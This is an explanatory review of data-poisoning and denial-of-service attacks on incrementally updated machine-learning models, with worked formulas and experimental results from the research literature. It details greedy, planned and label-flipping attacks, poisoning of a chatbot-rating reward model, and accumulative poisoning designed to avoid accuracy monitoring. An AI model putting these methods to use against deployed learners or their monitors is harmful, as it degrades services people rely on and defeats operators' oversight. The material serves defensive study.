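# Denial-of-service attacks on incremental machine learning, and how hardening and attack detection counter them

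## How incremental learners update, and why that exposes them

An incremental learner is a machine-learning model that updates as new data arrive, without retraining on all the earlier data. Operators use such models where conditions keep changing. Spam filters, malware classifiers and some chatbots, for example, have learned continuously from material that the public sent them. Anyone who supplies data therefore has some influence over the model. An adversary can use it for denial of service, either by raising the model's errors until it is useless or by making its updates require more computing power, memory or human labelling than the operator has. Security reinforcement, or hardening, limits what hostile data can do to the model, whether or not anyone notices them. Attack detection is meant to identify hostile data, or the people who send them, so that the operator can reject the data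 or reverse their effect.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

An early demonstration came in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, disabled SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has turned up in spam and in legitimate mail. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the word's raw spam score is

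s / (s + h)

The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of a message's most telling words, at most 150 of them, into a single score between 0 and 1. It labels the message legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

In the dictionary attack, the adversary sends emails filled with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, which raises the score of every word in them. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a certain word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam. Its raw score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails containing the word, the score is 0.83. A more common word, present in 500 legitimate and 50 spam messages, moves only from 0.09 to 0.23, so most of the damage comes from the many words that appear only occasionally.

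Nelson and colleagues tried this on a public collection of real email, with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. A spelling dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the emails were so long that at 2% of the messages they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. A trial defence that measured each message's effect on accuracy before training on it caught every attack email. But the adversary needed to know only the language of the victim's mail.

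Nelson and colleagues assumed that the organisation retrained its filter periodically, for instance every week. Retraining periodically rather than after each message makes little difference to SpamBayes, because its model consists of counts, which are the same whether the messages arrive singly or all at once. Learners that update by gradient steps can produce different models in the two cases.

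### The update loop

The standard example is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, chose as perhaps the most basic algorithm in wide use. The learner starts with some parameters and changes them after each example:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's parameters at step t, and (xₜ, yₜ) is the new example and its label. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that example. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way. The learning rate η scales the step. Many systems average the gradient over a small batch instead of using a single example. A learner that updates after each example or small batch is an online learner.

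For logistic regression, a simple classifier with labels +1 and −1, the step works out as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η yₜxₜ / (1 + exp(yₜ θₜ·xₜ))

The parameters move along the line of the input xₜ, so whoever chooses the input and its label chooses the direction of the movement. The factor 1/(1 + exp(yₜ θₜ·xₜ)) scales the distance. It is about 0.05 if the current model classifies the example correctly with some confidence, say with yₜ θₜ·xₜ = 3, and about 0.95 if the model is wrong with equal confidence, at −3. At these values, an example that contradicts the model moves it about twenty times as far as an example of the same size that agrees with it. These larger updates help the algorithm correct real mistakes, but they also make a few well-chosen examples useful to an attacker.

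Operators can also keep a model current by retraining it periodically. As Laishram and Phoha (2016) explain in *Curie*, an incremental system adjusts its classifier whenever new data come in, while a retraining system stores the data in a buffer and fits a new classifier after a fixed interval or when performance falls below a threshold. Both respond to concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in the relation that the model has to learn. Their example is a biometric system that recognises people partly by their walk, which changes for many reasons.

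Even without an adversary, a long run of new data can erase what an incremental learner learned earlier, because each gradient step uses only the new batch. Many incremental learners therefore keep a replay buffer, a store of past examples that they mix into later training. Laishram and Phoha's buffer instead holds data waiting for the next retraining, but hostile examples can remain in either kind.

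The update path covers everything from the arrival of data to the changed model. The system admits an example, obtains a label for it, computes the model update, applies it and stores the result. An attacker may interfere at any of these points.

### Degradation, exhaustion and integrity

Poisoning means supplying or altering training data or model updates to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by what they break. An "availability breakdown" disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, while an "integrity violation" makes the system produce the outputs the adversary wants. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines availability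 as "being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" and lists the poisoning of updated model parameters as a threat to it.

A degradation attack is poisoning that raises the model's overall error until the service is unusable. Researchers also call it an availability attack or an indiscriminate attack, and Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) call it denial-of-service poisoning in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*. How much error makes a service unusable depends on the service. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, which used offline training on small datasets, poisoning 10% of the data lowered average accuracy from 96% to 88%. Many services could remain usable after such a drop, but people stop using a spam filter once it loses even a small share of their legitimate mail.

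The damage can also spread beyond the learner. Nelson and colleagues recount an attack that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that derived blocking rules from suspicious network traffic. A hostile machine first made itself look suspicious, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate traffic. Autograph derived rules from this traffic, and those rules blocked legitimate users.

An exhaustion attack targets the computation, memory, energy, or human labeling time that updating consumes, and it leaves the model's accuracy intact, at least at first. The nearest entry in the NIST taxonomy is the energy-latency attack, which works through queries to a model already in use. An exhaustion attack on an incremental learner instead uses the data from which the model updates.

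Integrity attacks cause chosen errors while the model otherwise works normally. They include backdoors, which make the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a particular pattern. The boundary between integrity and degradation attacks is less firm than the definitions suggest. Nelson and colleagues also tested a "focused" attack, in which, for example, a dishonest contractor sends spam full of a competitor's company and product names so that the filter will block the competitor's bid. An attacker who sent 300 emails against a mailbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases. They counted this as an attack on availability because legitimate mail failed to arrive, whereas Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples under integrity. Either label is defensible, but results for one chosen message are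 weak evidence of how easily an attacker can ruin a whole filter.

### Where the exposure comes from

Any learner that trains on outside data can be poisoned, whether it retrains periodically or updates incrementally. Incremental updating adds to this exposure, partly because the order of the data affects the result. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, observe that offline training typically looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss on a fixed dataset, so the order of examples doesn't matter. In online gradient descent, each step starts where the previous one ended, so changing one example changes every later model. The same hostile example may do much more harm at one position than at another, especially if the learning rate falls over time and early steps are longer. An attacker choosing 10 positions in a stream of 1,000 has more than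 10²³ options. An operator who retrains from a buffer can remove most of the attacker's advantage from ordering by shuffling the data.

An attacker can also adapt to the current model. Someone using the service as an ordinary customer can send a batch, see how the answers change, and design the next batch accordingly. This helps because, with the logistic step, the most effective examples are those the current model gets confidently wrong, and these change as the model updates. Periodic retraining provides this feedback only once per cycle, or about fifty times a year if the model is retrained weekly, while an online learner may provide it that many times in a minute.

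Speed also limits review. A person could in principle look through a week's buffer before retraining, though few organisations could read every message, and Nelson and colleagues left this possibility out of their study. An online learner trains on each example as it arrives, so any check has to be automatic. Wang and colleagues represent such checks by a "feasible set", a region of permitted examples. The learner trains on examples inside the region and discards the rest. Their attacker knows the region's boundaries and designs examples that fall within them.

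An accepted example can keep affecting the model after the example itself is deleted. The update rule keeps no record of which data produced the parameters θₜ, and every later update builds on them. To undo a hostile example's effect, the operator needs a copy of the model saved before the example was accepted, along with the clean data that arrived afterwards. A system that retrains from scratch is less exposed because it discards its old parameters at every cycle, but any poisoned data it reuses will also affect the next model.

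Hostile data can also be mistaken for drift. A rise in error or an unfamiliar kind of input may mean an attack, or it may mean the kind of change in the world that incremental learning exists to handle. A filter strict enough to exclude everything unfamiliar would also exclude the data the model most needs to learn from. Wang and colleagues note that, in a simple case, a tight limit on the size of inputs slows poisoning but also rejects clean examples and slows learning. Periodic retraining has the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants, which operators often retrain because the plants' readings shift over time. An adversary can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the new detector will then classify a real attack as normal operation.

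### What the attacker knows and can do

Claims that an attack succeeds, or that a defence stops it, mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a substitute model on similar data. A black-box attacker has little beyond the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, although Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows the system's purpose, and so roughly what data it learned from. ETSI draws similar distinctions, calling them full, partial and zero knowledge.

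White-box tests show the worst that could happen, which helps in judging defences but is less useful for estimating how likely an attack is. Even a well-known attack can be hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues list the SpamBayes attack as white-box, but Nelson and colleagues' original description is closer to black-box, since their basic attacker had a dictionary and no access to the victim's mail. The original account seems the better guide, and it makes the attack more worrying because the attacker needs less knowledge.

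The NIST taxonomy distinguishes attackers who control training data from those who control the model. An attacker who controls the model can tamper with its parameters directly or send false updates in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model and send in their changes. Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them. Examples include the SpamBayes attack and attacks on malware classifiers that take their labels from antivirus software.

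For incremental learners in particular, the timing of the attack and the measure of its success matter as much as knowledge. Wang and colleagues define two adversaries:

| | Semi-online adversary | Fully-online adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | the whole clean stream, including future data | the stream up to the present |
| May insert examples | anywhere, up to a fixed number | only at positions set in advance |
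| Succeeds by | controlling the final model, for example giving it high error | raising the loss on clean examples over the whole stream |

The semi-online adversary suits a model that an operator trains on a stream and then uses, while the fully-online adversary suits one that people rely on while it learns, such as a share-price predictor. The terms changed meaning between papers. In Wang and Chaudhuri's original 2018 definitions, both adversaries knew the entire stream and could modify a limited number of examples anywhere in it. They differed only in whether the attack was judged on the final model or on the whole run. Because a real attacker cannot know future data, experimental results for the 2018 adversaries, and for the semi-online adversary under either definition, are best read as estimates of the damage in conditions that unusually favour the attacker.

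### Cases outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. Learners that update from public input give the public some of that control, and all three real incidents in the NIST taxonomy involve models that kept updating after release.

The usual example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations with users. Within hours it was posting highly offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns to corrupt Gmail's filter so that later malicious mail would get through. A third case involves VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service that classifies malware. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone submitted many similar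 but not identical samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify that family.

Tay fits the definition of a degradation attack only loosely. Users changed the model through its update path, and the service ended. But the problem was what the chatbot said, not a general rise in error, and it went offline because Microsoft decided to remove it. ETSI discusses the episode under bias rather than poisoning, and adds that such problems are hard to isolate as cybersecurity issues. The Gmail and VirusTotal attackers targeted integrity, since they needed the service to keep working for everyone else while it let their own material through. None of the three incidents is a clear case of general error making a learner useless, and none involves exhausting the resources for updates.

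ETSI remarks that many attacks in the research literature have never happened in practice because attackers lacked a motive or reward. That may explain part of the pattern, since attackers more obviously profit from slipping ransomware past a classifier than from wrecking it. However, Nelson and colleagues identified a motive for spammers, because a frustrated user who turns off the filter will see all the spam.

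## Raising the error one update at a time

In a degradation attack on an online learner, each hostile example changes the model a little through an ordinary update, and the changes add up. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a learner that only estimates an average.

### A running mean under attack

Suppose the learner stores a single number w and, after each new point x, moves it a twentieth of the way towards x:

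w ← w + 0.05 (x − w)

This is online gradient descent on the loss ½(x − w)², with a learning rate of 0.05. Every clean point is 0, so the correct value of w is also 0. An attacker makes one point in ten, at random, a 10. The average incoming point is then 1, and if w starts at 0, its expected value after t steps is

E[wₜ] = 1 − 0.95ᵗ

This reaches 0.64 after 20 steps and tends to 1.0. The limit is the hostile share multiplied by the hostile value, and it does not depend on the learning rate. A higher rate approaches the limit sooner (0.88 after 20 steps at a rate of 0.1) but makes w fluctuate more around it. The long-run standard deviation of w is about 0.48 at the lower rate and about 0.69 at the higher one.

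Once the attack stops, each clean point removes 5% of the remaining shift, so 36% of it is left after 20 clean points and less than 1% after 100. This learner recovers without the operator's help, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep sending hostile points.

Many learners use a rate that shrinks over time, because shorter steps let the model settle. If the rate at step t is 1/t, w is the average of everything received so far. An attack on the first 20 points gives w an expected value of 1.0. Half of that shift remains after 20 clean points and a sixth after 100, so recovery is much slower than at the constant rate. But late attacks affect this learner less. After 1,000 clean points, 20 steps of the same attack raise the expected value of w to only 0.02, while the constant-rate learner would again reach 0.64.

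The learning rate therefore determines which points most affect the final model. At a constant rate, the newest points count most, since each point's influence fades by 5% per step. At a rate of 1/t, all points count equally. At a smaller rate, such as 1/(2t), the earliest points count most, because later steps are too short to offset their influence.

While the attack continues, more data do not bring w back to 0. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related limit for continual learners, which train on a sequence of tasks, each with its own dataset. The learners they study limit forgetting by penalising distance from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks with data that shift the average, then on some problems no choice of penalty can guarantee that the excess error falls to zero, because the learner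 cannot distinguish the shift from a legitimate change in the tasks. Noise that averages to zero rules out this guarantee only if its permitted size grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

The theorem concerns whether the error vanishes, but an error that never vanishes may still be tolerable. For example, a shift of 1.0 would hardly matter if the legitimate values were in the hundreds. The proof also does not cover learners that rely on stored examples, which Hu and Duan use only for comparison in their experiments.

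### The greedy attack

Against the running mean, the attacker sends the largest number the system accepts. A model with many parameters has no obvious worst input, so the attacker has to calculate one. The greedy attack chooses the point that will most raise the loss on a validation set after the next update.

Let A(w) be the loss of model w on clean examples that the attacker holds. The learner takes its usual gradient step on the hostile point xₚ, with loss L and learning rate η, and so moves from wₙ to wₙ₊₁. The attacker wants the permitted xₚ for which A(wₙ₊₁) is largest. By the chain rule, the gradient of A with respect to the hostile point is

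∇ₓA = −η · ∇ₓ∇_w L(xₚ, wₙ) · ∇A(wₙ₊₁)

The last factor is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the validation loss fastest. The middle factor is how the learner's step changes when the attacker alters the point. The attacker starts from an example, usually with a fixed label, and moves it a little along this gradient, repeating until the loss stops rising or the point reaches the edge of the permitted region. With A(w) = w² for the running mean, the gradient is 2η wₙ₊₁. This is positive whenever wₙ₊₁ is positive, so the attacker raises xₚ to the limit of 10.

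Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) set out the attack in this form in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*. They note that it is a one-level optimisation problem, whereas the offline version has two levels. Offline, the attacker maximises the validation loss of a model that minimises the training loss on the clean and hostile data together. Each time the attacker tries a change to a hostile point, they must therefore solve the training problem again or approximate its solution. Online, one formula gives the next model, and a standard approximation avoids computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

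However, a point designed for the model wₙ is the worst point only for that model. If clean examples arrive first, they will change the model's parameters before the attack point reaches it, and the attacker cannot predict the new parameters without predicting those examples. Collinge and colleagues compare this to overfitting, since the attack fits one state of the model too closely.

Even an attacker who knows all the data can do less damage by choosing hostile points one at a time than by choosing them together. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives an offline example in which adding the best single point and then the best second point does less damage than adding the best pair.

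Collinge and colleagues address the unknown clean points with a compounding strategy. The attacker first trains a copy of the victim's model. Before calculating each new hostile point, the attacker draws a random sample of clean data, adds the hostile points made so far, and trains the copy on the mixture for one pass. Each point is therefore designed for a model that has already trained on some hostile data and a different selection of clean examples. The attacker chooses the size of the clean sample to match the share of hostile data they expect to achieve.

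They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against a logistic regression classifier that updated on batches of 32. With 10% of the points hostile, confusion between the digits 6 and 9 rose from 12% to 25%. The overall error rose less because the attack involved only two of the ten digits. This narrow target makes the attack closer to an integrity attack than to denial of service. A second experiment used 17% hostile points to target general error, mainly to test one of the paper's two defences.

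In these experiments the attacker had the victim's training set, which is a bad case for the defender. The experiments also did not include a plain greedy attack for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage is due to compounding.

### Choosing where in the stream to strike

Wang and Chaudhuri gave their attacker still more knowledge. It sees the whole stream in advance and can alter up to K examples. In the semi-online version the attacker targets the final model, and in the fully-online version it targets the model throughout the run. The learner forces each feature into the range from −1 to 1, so the attacker cannot succeed by using enormous inputs.

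The attacker wants a high classification error, but an error count has no useful gradient, so Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with the logistic loss on a held-out set. Maximising that loss can leave the search stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label, so they reversed every label in the held-out set and had the attacker push the learner towards fitting the reversed labels. To find the effect of altering one example, they applied the chain rule through all the updates that followed it. Neighbouring examples share most of this calculation, so computing the gradients for a stream of T examples with d features takes time proportional to Td².

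The attacker still has to decide which examples to alter. The Incremental Attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient until it has used its budget of K examples. The Interval Attack tries blocks of K consecutive examples and keeps the most damaging block. The Teach-and-Reinforce Attack uses part of the budget at the beginning to teach the learner the wrong classifier, then spaces the rest evenly along the stream to reinforce that classifier.

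Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on logistic regression with streams of 400 examples. They used artificial two-dimensional points, MNIST digits (1 against 7), clothing images (sandals against boots) and a public spam dataset. The learner began with a model trained on separate clean data, and without an attack its accuracy was above 90% in every case. They tested a constant learning rate, one that fell slowly (as 1/√t) and one that fell fast (as 1/t).

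The Incremental and Interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most over the whole run. The best of them always beat two simpler attackers, one that flipped labels and another that used an offline method and ignored the order of the data. They were highly effective on every task except the artificial one. The positions chosen by the Incremental and Interval attacks depended on the learning rate and on the attacker's aim:

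| Learning rate | Final model counts | Whole run counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

This is consistent with the running mean, where the newest points have the most weight if the rate is constant and the earliest have the most if it falls fast enough. Early changes also have more time to do harm if every intermediate model counts, not just the final one.

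All three attacks worked best against fast decay, and the final model was easier to damage than performance over the whole run. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that in both cases the result depends heavily on relatively few examples. They recommend methods that spread this dependence over more examples, such as predicting with the average of the models from the second half of the stream, but did not test whether averaging helps.

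Some of these experiments let the attacker alter more of the stream than most outsiders could. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded the positions of the Interval Attack, they let it alter 10% of the stream in the image tasks, 20% in the spam task and 40% in the artificial one.

### Poisoning as optimal control

An attacker who cannot see the future can still plan for it. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the learner as a system to steer, much as an engineer might steer a chemical plant. The state of the system is the current model θₜ together with the clean point zₜ that has just arrived. The attacker's action is to replace zₜ with another point aₜ, at a running cost of

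gₜ = λ · (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker values the goal relative to keeping the changes small. The attacker minimises the expected total of these costs, with the cost at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value.

To do this exactly, the attacker would need to know the distribution of the clean data. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker estimate it from the points seen so far. In their first method, known as model predictive control, the attacker samples future data from this estimate, plans the best sequence of changes for the next h steps, carries out only the first, and then plans again with the new data. The second method uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy once, in advance. It does not require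 the learner's update formula, so it can also work when the attacker does not know how the learner operates.

In a toy example, attackers who planned ahead did much better than a greedy one. The clean data formed two groups centred at −1 and +1, and the learner estimated the centres, starting from −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to drive these estimates out to −3 and +3. With no attack, the attacker's cost over 500 steps was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step, reduced it to 3,372. Two planning methods reduced it to 1,265 and 1,267, close to the 1,256 of a "clairvoyant" attacker who knew the whole stream. The greedy attacker made only small changes, which the clean data soon outweighed. The planners made large changes early on to move the model quickly, and could then hold it in place with small ones.

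Ten experiments on real datasets, half with online logistic regression, gave a similar result. In all ten, greedy attacks were only slightly better than no attack. Planning matched the clairvoyant attacker in the seven where it looked 80 steps ahead. In the other three, the researchers could compute only 20 steps ahead, and the pre-trained policy did better than planning. They allowed up to 24 hours of computing on a 12-core machine for a 300-step attack, so this kind of planning would have been too slow against a fast stream, at least on 2019 hardware.

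Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from it by ε in total, the extra cost is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step. The bound shrinks as the attacker sees more data, and in their experimental setting it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 it is about 9,900Cε, while no attack can cost more than 100C in total, so it is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that attackers can do without this knowledge.

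Zhang and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence about denial of service. In the real-data tests, the attacker steered the model towards a randomly chosen target, and they measured the model's distance from that target combined with the attacker's effort. Their framework also covers an attacker who only wants to push the model away from a good solution, but they did not test that case. They used a single learning rate, so the experiments do not show how the learning rate affects an attack.

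### A theory of label attacks

A later paper, *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023), analyzes attack strength and batch size for an attacker who changes only the labels. In its model, a "teacher" supplies the correct labels and a "student" learns from what it receives. The attacker moves each label a fraction *a* of the way from the correct value to a target value. Larger changes carry a larger penalty for the attacker, scaled by a parameter *C*, and the strength of the attack is 1/*C*.

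They measure the damage by a relative distance d, which is 0 if the student agrees with the teacher and 1 if it agrees with the attacker's target. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best attack eventually gives

d = 1 / (C + 1)

As the attack gets stronger, d rises smoothly, but accuracy can collapse suddenly. If the attacker wants every label reversed, the student's weights end up at (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. At C = 1.1, d is 0.48, and the weights are tiny but still point the right way, so the student classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.9, d is 0.53, so the weights have changed sign and every answer is wrong. The student's raw outputs shrink almost to nothing before the collapse, but an operator who watched only accuracy would have no warning.

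For smaller batches, Margiotta and colleagues analyse a greedy attacker, who plans only for the next update. With P examples in a batch, the average student settles at

d = 1 / (1 + C·P/(P + 2))

At C = 1 this is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. The weights vanish at the halfway point, d = 0.5, which single examples reach at C = 3, with an attack a third as strong as large batches require. Single examples are easier to attack because the attacker can tailor the change to each one, whereas a single change applied to a whole batch has to work on average. Large batches therefore don't protect against an attacker who can adjust each label separately, because that attacker achieves the single-example result at any batch size. Small batches also make the student fluctuate more, so its average accuracy falls gradually rather than suddenly.

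The learning rate does not appear in these formulas. As with the running mean, it mainly affects how quickly the model reaches its final state.

In the simulations of Margiotta and colleagues, greedy attacks on a linear student did almost as well as clairvoyant ones, even with single examples. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found greed nearly useless, but much of the difference comes from how the two groups define "greedy". The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues multiplies the harm to the next model by a weight that reflects how long the change will last. In the linear simulations, the theoretical value of this weight is 50. The weight matters because the effects of an attack accumulate. In the running mean, for example, a shift in w shrinks by 5% a step, so its total effect over time is 20 times its immediate effect, and an attacker who counts only the immediate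 effect will attack far too weakly. Margiotta and colleagues also measured the state in which the student finally settled, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored attacks from the first step, including the early period when planning helps most.

Margiotta and colleagues checked the theory on two image tasks. They updated every parameter of a logistic regression model and a small neural network to classify MNIST digits, and only the last layer of two larger pre-trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In all four cases, accuracy collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength, and models updated on smaller batches were more vulnerable. Other results fit the theory less closely. The networks differed in robustness, and in the pre-trained ones a regularisation term kept the student some distance from the teacher even when the attack was negligible. The small neural network took so long to test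 that they ran each setting only once.

In the theory, the attacker has a great deal of control. At the critical point for large batches, a is 0.5, so the attacker moves every label in the stream halfway to its opposite, which leaves no information in the labels. Margiotta and colleagues also consider an attacker who reaches only a share ρ of each batch. In large batches this multiplies the effective cost by 1/ρ, so at C = 1 an attacker with a tenth of the labels achieves a d of only 0.09. Such an attacker could compensate by pushing labels well beyond the target, but if labels can only be right or reversed, d in large batches cannot exceed the hostile share, just as the running mean cannot settle above the hostile share times the hostile value. In this model, 10% of the labels would then not be enough to cause the collapse. The learners also had no defences, and their clean data did not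 drift.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the current model at each step and, with a fixed probability, supplies the next point. The paper derives a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the learner's long-run average loss under any such attack. Its examples include the running mean in 20 dimensions, with optional added noise, and a linear classifier.

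Tests of the classifier used pairs of classes from three image datasets, with between 1% and 5% of the points hostile. The attacks included label flips and two methods that followed the gradient of the loss. None pushed the loss above the certified limit, so the worst possible loss lies between that limit and the loss caused by the strongest attack tested.

Bose and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict how helpful people would find a chatbot's answers. Developers use models of this kind to train chatbots on human ratings. Poor choices of learning rate and regularisation made the model noticeably easier to poison. The learning rate therefore matters more here than in the formulas for label attacks. The two results are compatible because a running mean settles at the same average whatever the learning rate, but fluctuates more at higher rates, which adds to the loss.

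Poisoning a single task can lower a continual learner's accuracy on other tasks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) examines learners that keep no past examples. An attack that shifted the data of one task mainly lowered accuracy on earlier tasks. Another, which planted misleading patterns in the data, lowered accuracy on later tasks as well. When the same kind of model was trained on all the tasks together, the classes the attacker had not poisoned were unaffected. But the attacker had to poison a large part of the chosen task's data, and 4% was not enough.

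Smaller shares of hostile files can matter when the labels are wrong. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tests a detector that keeps taking in new files for training. The attacker slightly modified malicious programs, and the pipeline labelled them harmless. In the most damaging case, each program gained two extra imported functions, the hostile files made up 2.85% of the data, and the detector caught 86% of malware. In four other versions of the attack, with heavier or different modifications and a hostile share of 5% to 7%, it caught about 93%. Performance stayed stable when the pipeline labelled the modified files correctly.

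Some of that loss may have been easy to reverse. The detector ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost equally well in all five cases (0.992 to 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In the worst case, it used a higher threshold for calling a file malicious and raised false alarms on 0.9% of harmless files, compared with about 2% in the others. A lower threshold might have caught many of the missed files but raised more false alarms.

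Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five learners based on decision trees, which classified network traffic from internet-connected devices as it arrived. The attacker flipped labels at random. With 40% of them flipped, three of the learners lost accuracy and two did not:

| Learner | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 | 0.191 |
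| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 | 0.286 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 | 0.839 |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 | 0.942 |

The last two learners, which look immune, score exactly what a model would get by giving every input the more common label, if that label made up 94.2% of the data. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels leaves the same label in the majority, so it would not change such a model's answers. When Nwokoye and colleagues flipped every label, both learners' scores fell to 0.058, the share of the rarer class. On clean data, none of the five learners did better than always guessing the more common label, so their apparent robustness may only mean that they had learned little.

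The collapse of the first two learners is harder to explain, because most labels were still correct. The experiment used one dataset without repeated runs, and some of its other results are erratic. When Nwokoye and colleagues added random noise to the inputs instead of changing labels, Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell to 0.607 with 40% of the examples affected but was 0.942 with all of them affected.

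## Preparing a model to collapse on a later update

A greedy attack usually lowers accuracy a little at a time, so an operator who tracks accuracy may stop it before the model becomes useless. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed accumulative poisoning to evade such monitoring in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. The attacker first sends a series of batches that barely affect accuracy but make the model unusually sensitive to a later trigger batch. A single update on the trigger batch then causes most of the damage.

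### How earlier batches increase the damage

Suppose the learner takes a gradient step on a batch S with learning rate η. If the step is small, the loss on a validation set V after the update is approximately

L(V; θ) − η ∇L(V; θ) · ∇L(S; θ)

where θ is the model before the update. The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the update then lowers the validation loss. Clean batches usually have this effect on a healthy model. If the product is negative, the update raises the loss, and a more negative product means a larger rise.

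An attacker who poisons only the final batch controls S but not θ. Both gradients also depend on θ, which the learner's earlier batches determine, so an attacker who poisons those batches too can make the gradients larger or make them point in more opposed directions.

A two-parameter model shows how this can happen without any visible change in performance. Suppose it predicts uv and its loss is half the squared error. The correct answer is 1, but the target in the trigger batch is 1.2 because of ordinary sampling error. A model with u = 1 and v = 1.1 predicts 1.1, and so does a model with u = 10 and v = 0.11. For both, the dot product of the loss gradients for targets 1 and 1.2 is −0.01(u² + v²), which is −0.022 for the first model and −1.0 for the second. After one gradient step on the trigger batch at a learning rate of 0.1, the first model predicts 1.12 and the second predicts 2.10.

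The approximation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. For the second model, it predicts that the loss will rise by 0.10, but the loss actually rises by 0.60. An attacker can use the approximation to choose batches but needs an experiment to measure how much damage they do.

### Burn-in, accumulation and trigger

In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the burn-in phase, the model trained on clean data for 40 passes, or 20,000 updates on batches of 100.

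The accumulation phase followed. At each step the attacker replaces the incoming clean batch Bₜ with an altered version, whose gradient should point as nearly as possible along

∇L(Bₜ; θₜ) + λ ∇[∇L(V; θₜ) · ∇L(S; θₜ)]

The first term is the clean batch's gradient, so following it preserves accuracy. The second is the direction in which the dot product rises fastest. The learner steps in the opposite direction, so each update makes the product more negative. The weight λ balances the two aims. Strictly, the second term should use the model as it will be when the trigger batch arrives, but the attacker can't know that model in advance and uses the current one instead.

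The attacker also sets a tolerance γ, the most that preparation may raise the validation loss. In the image experiments, Pang and colleagues stopped preparation early if accuracy fell below a threshold, such as 80% for CIFAR-10. The trigger batch, which could be poisoned or entirely clean, came immediately after the last preparatory batch.

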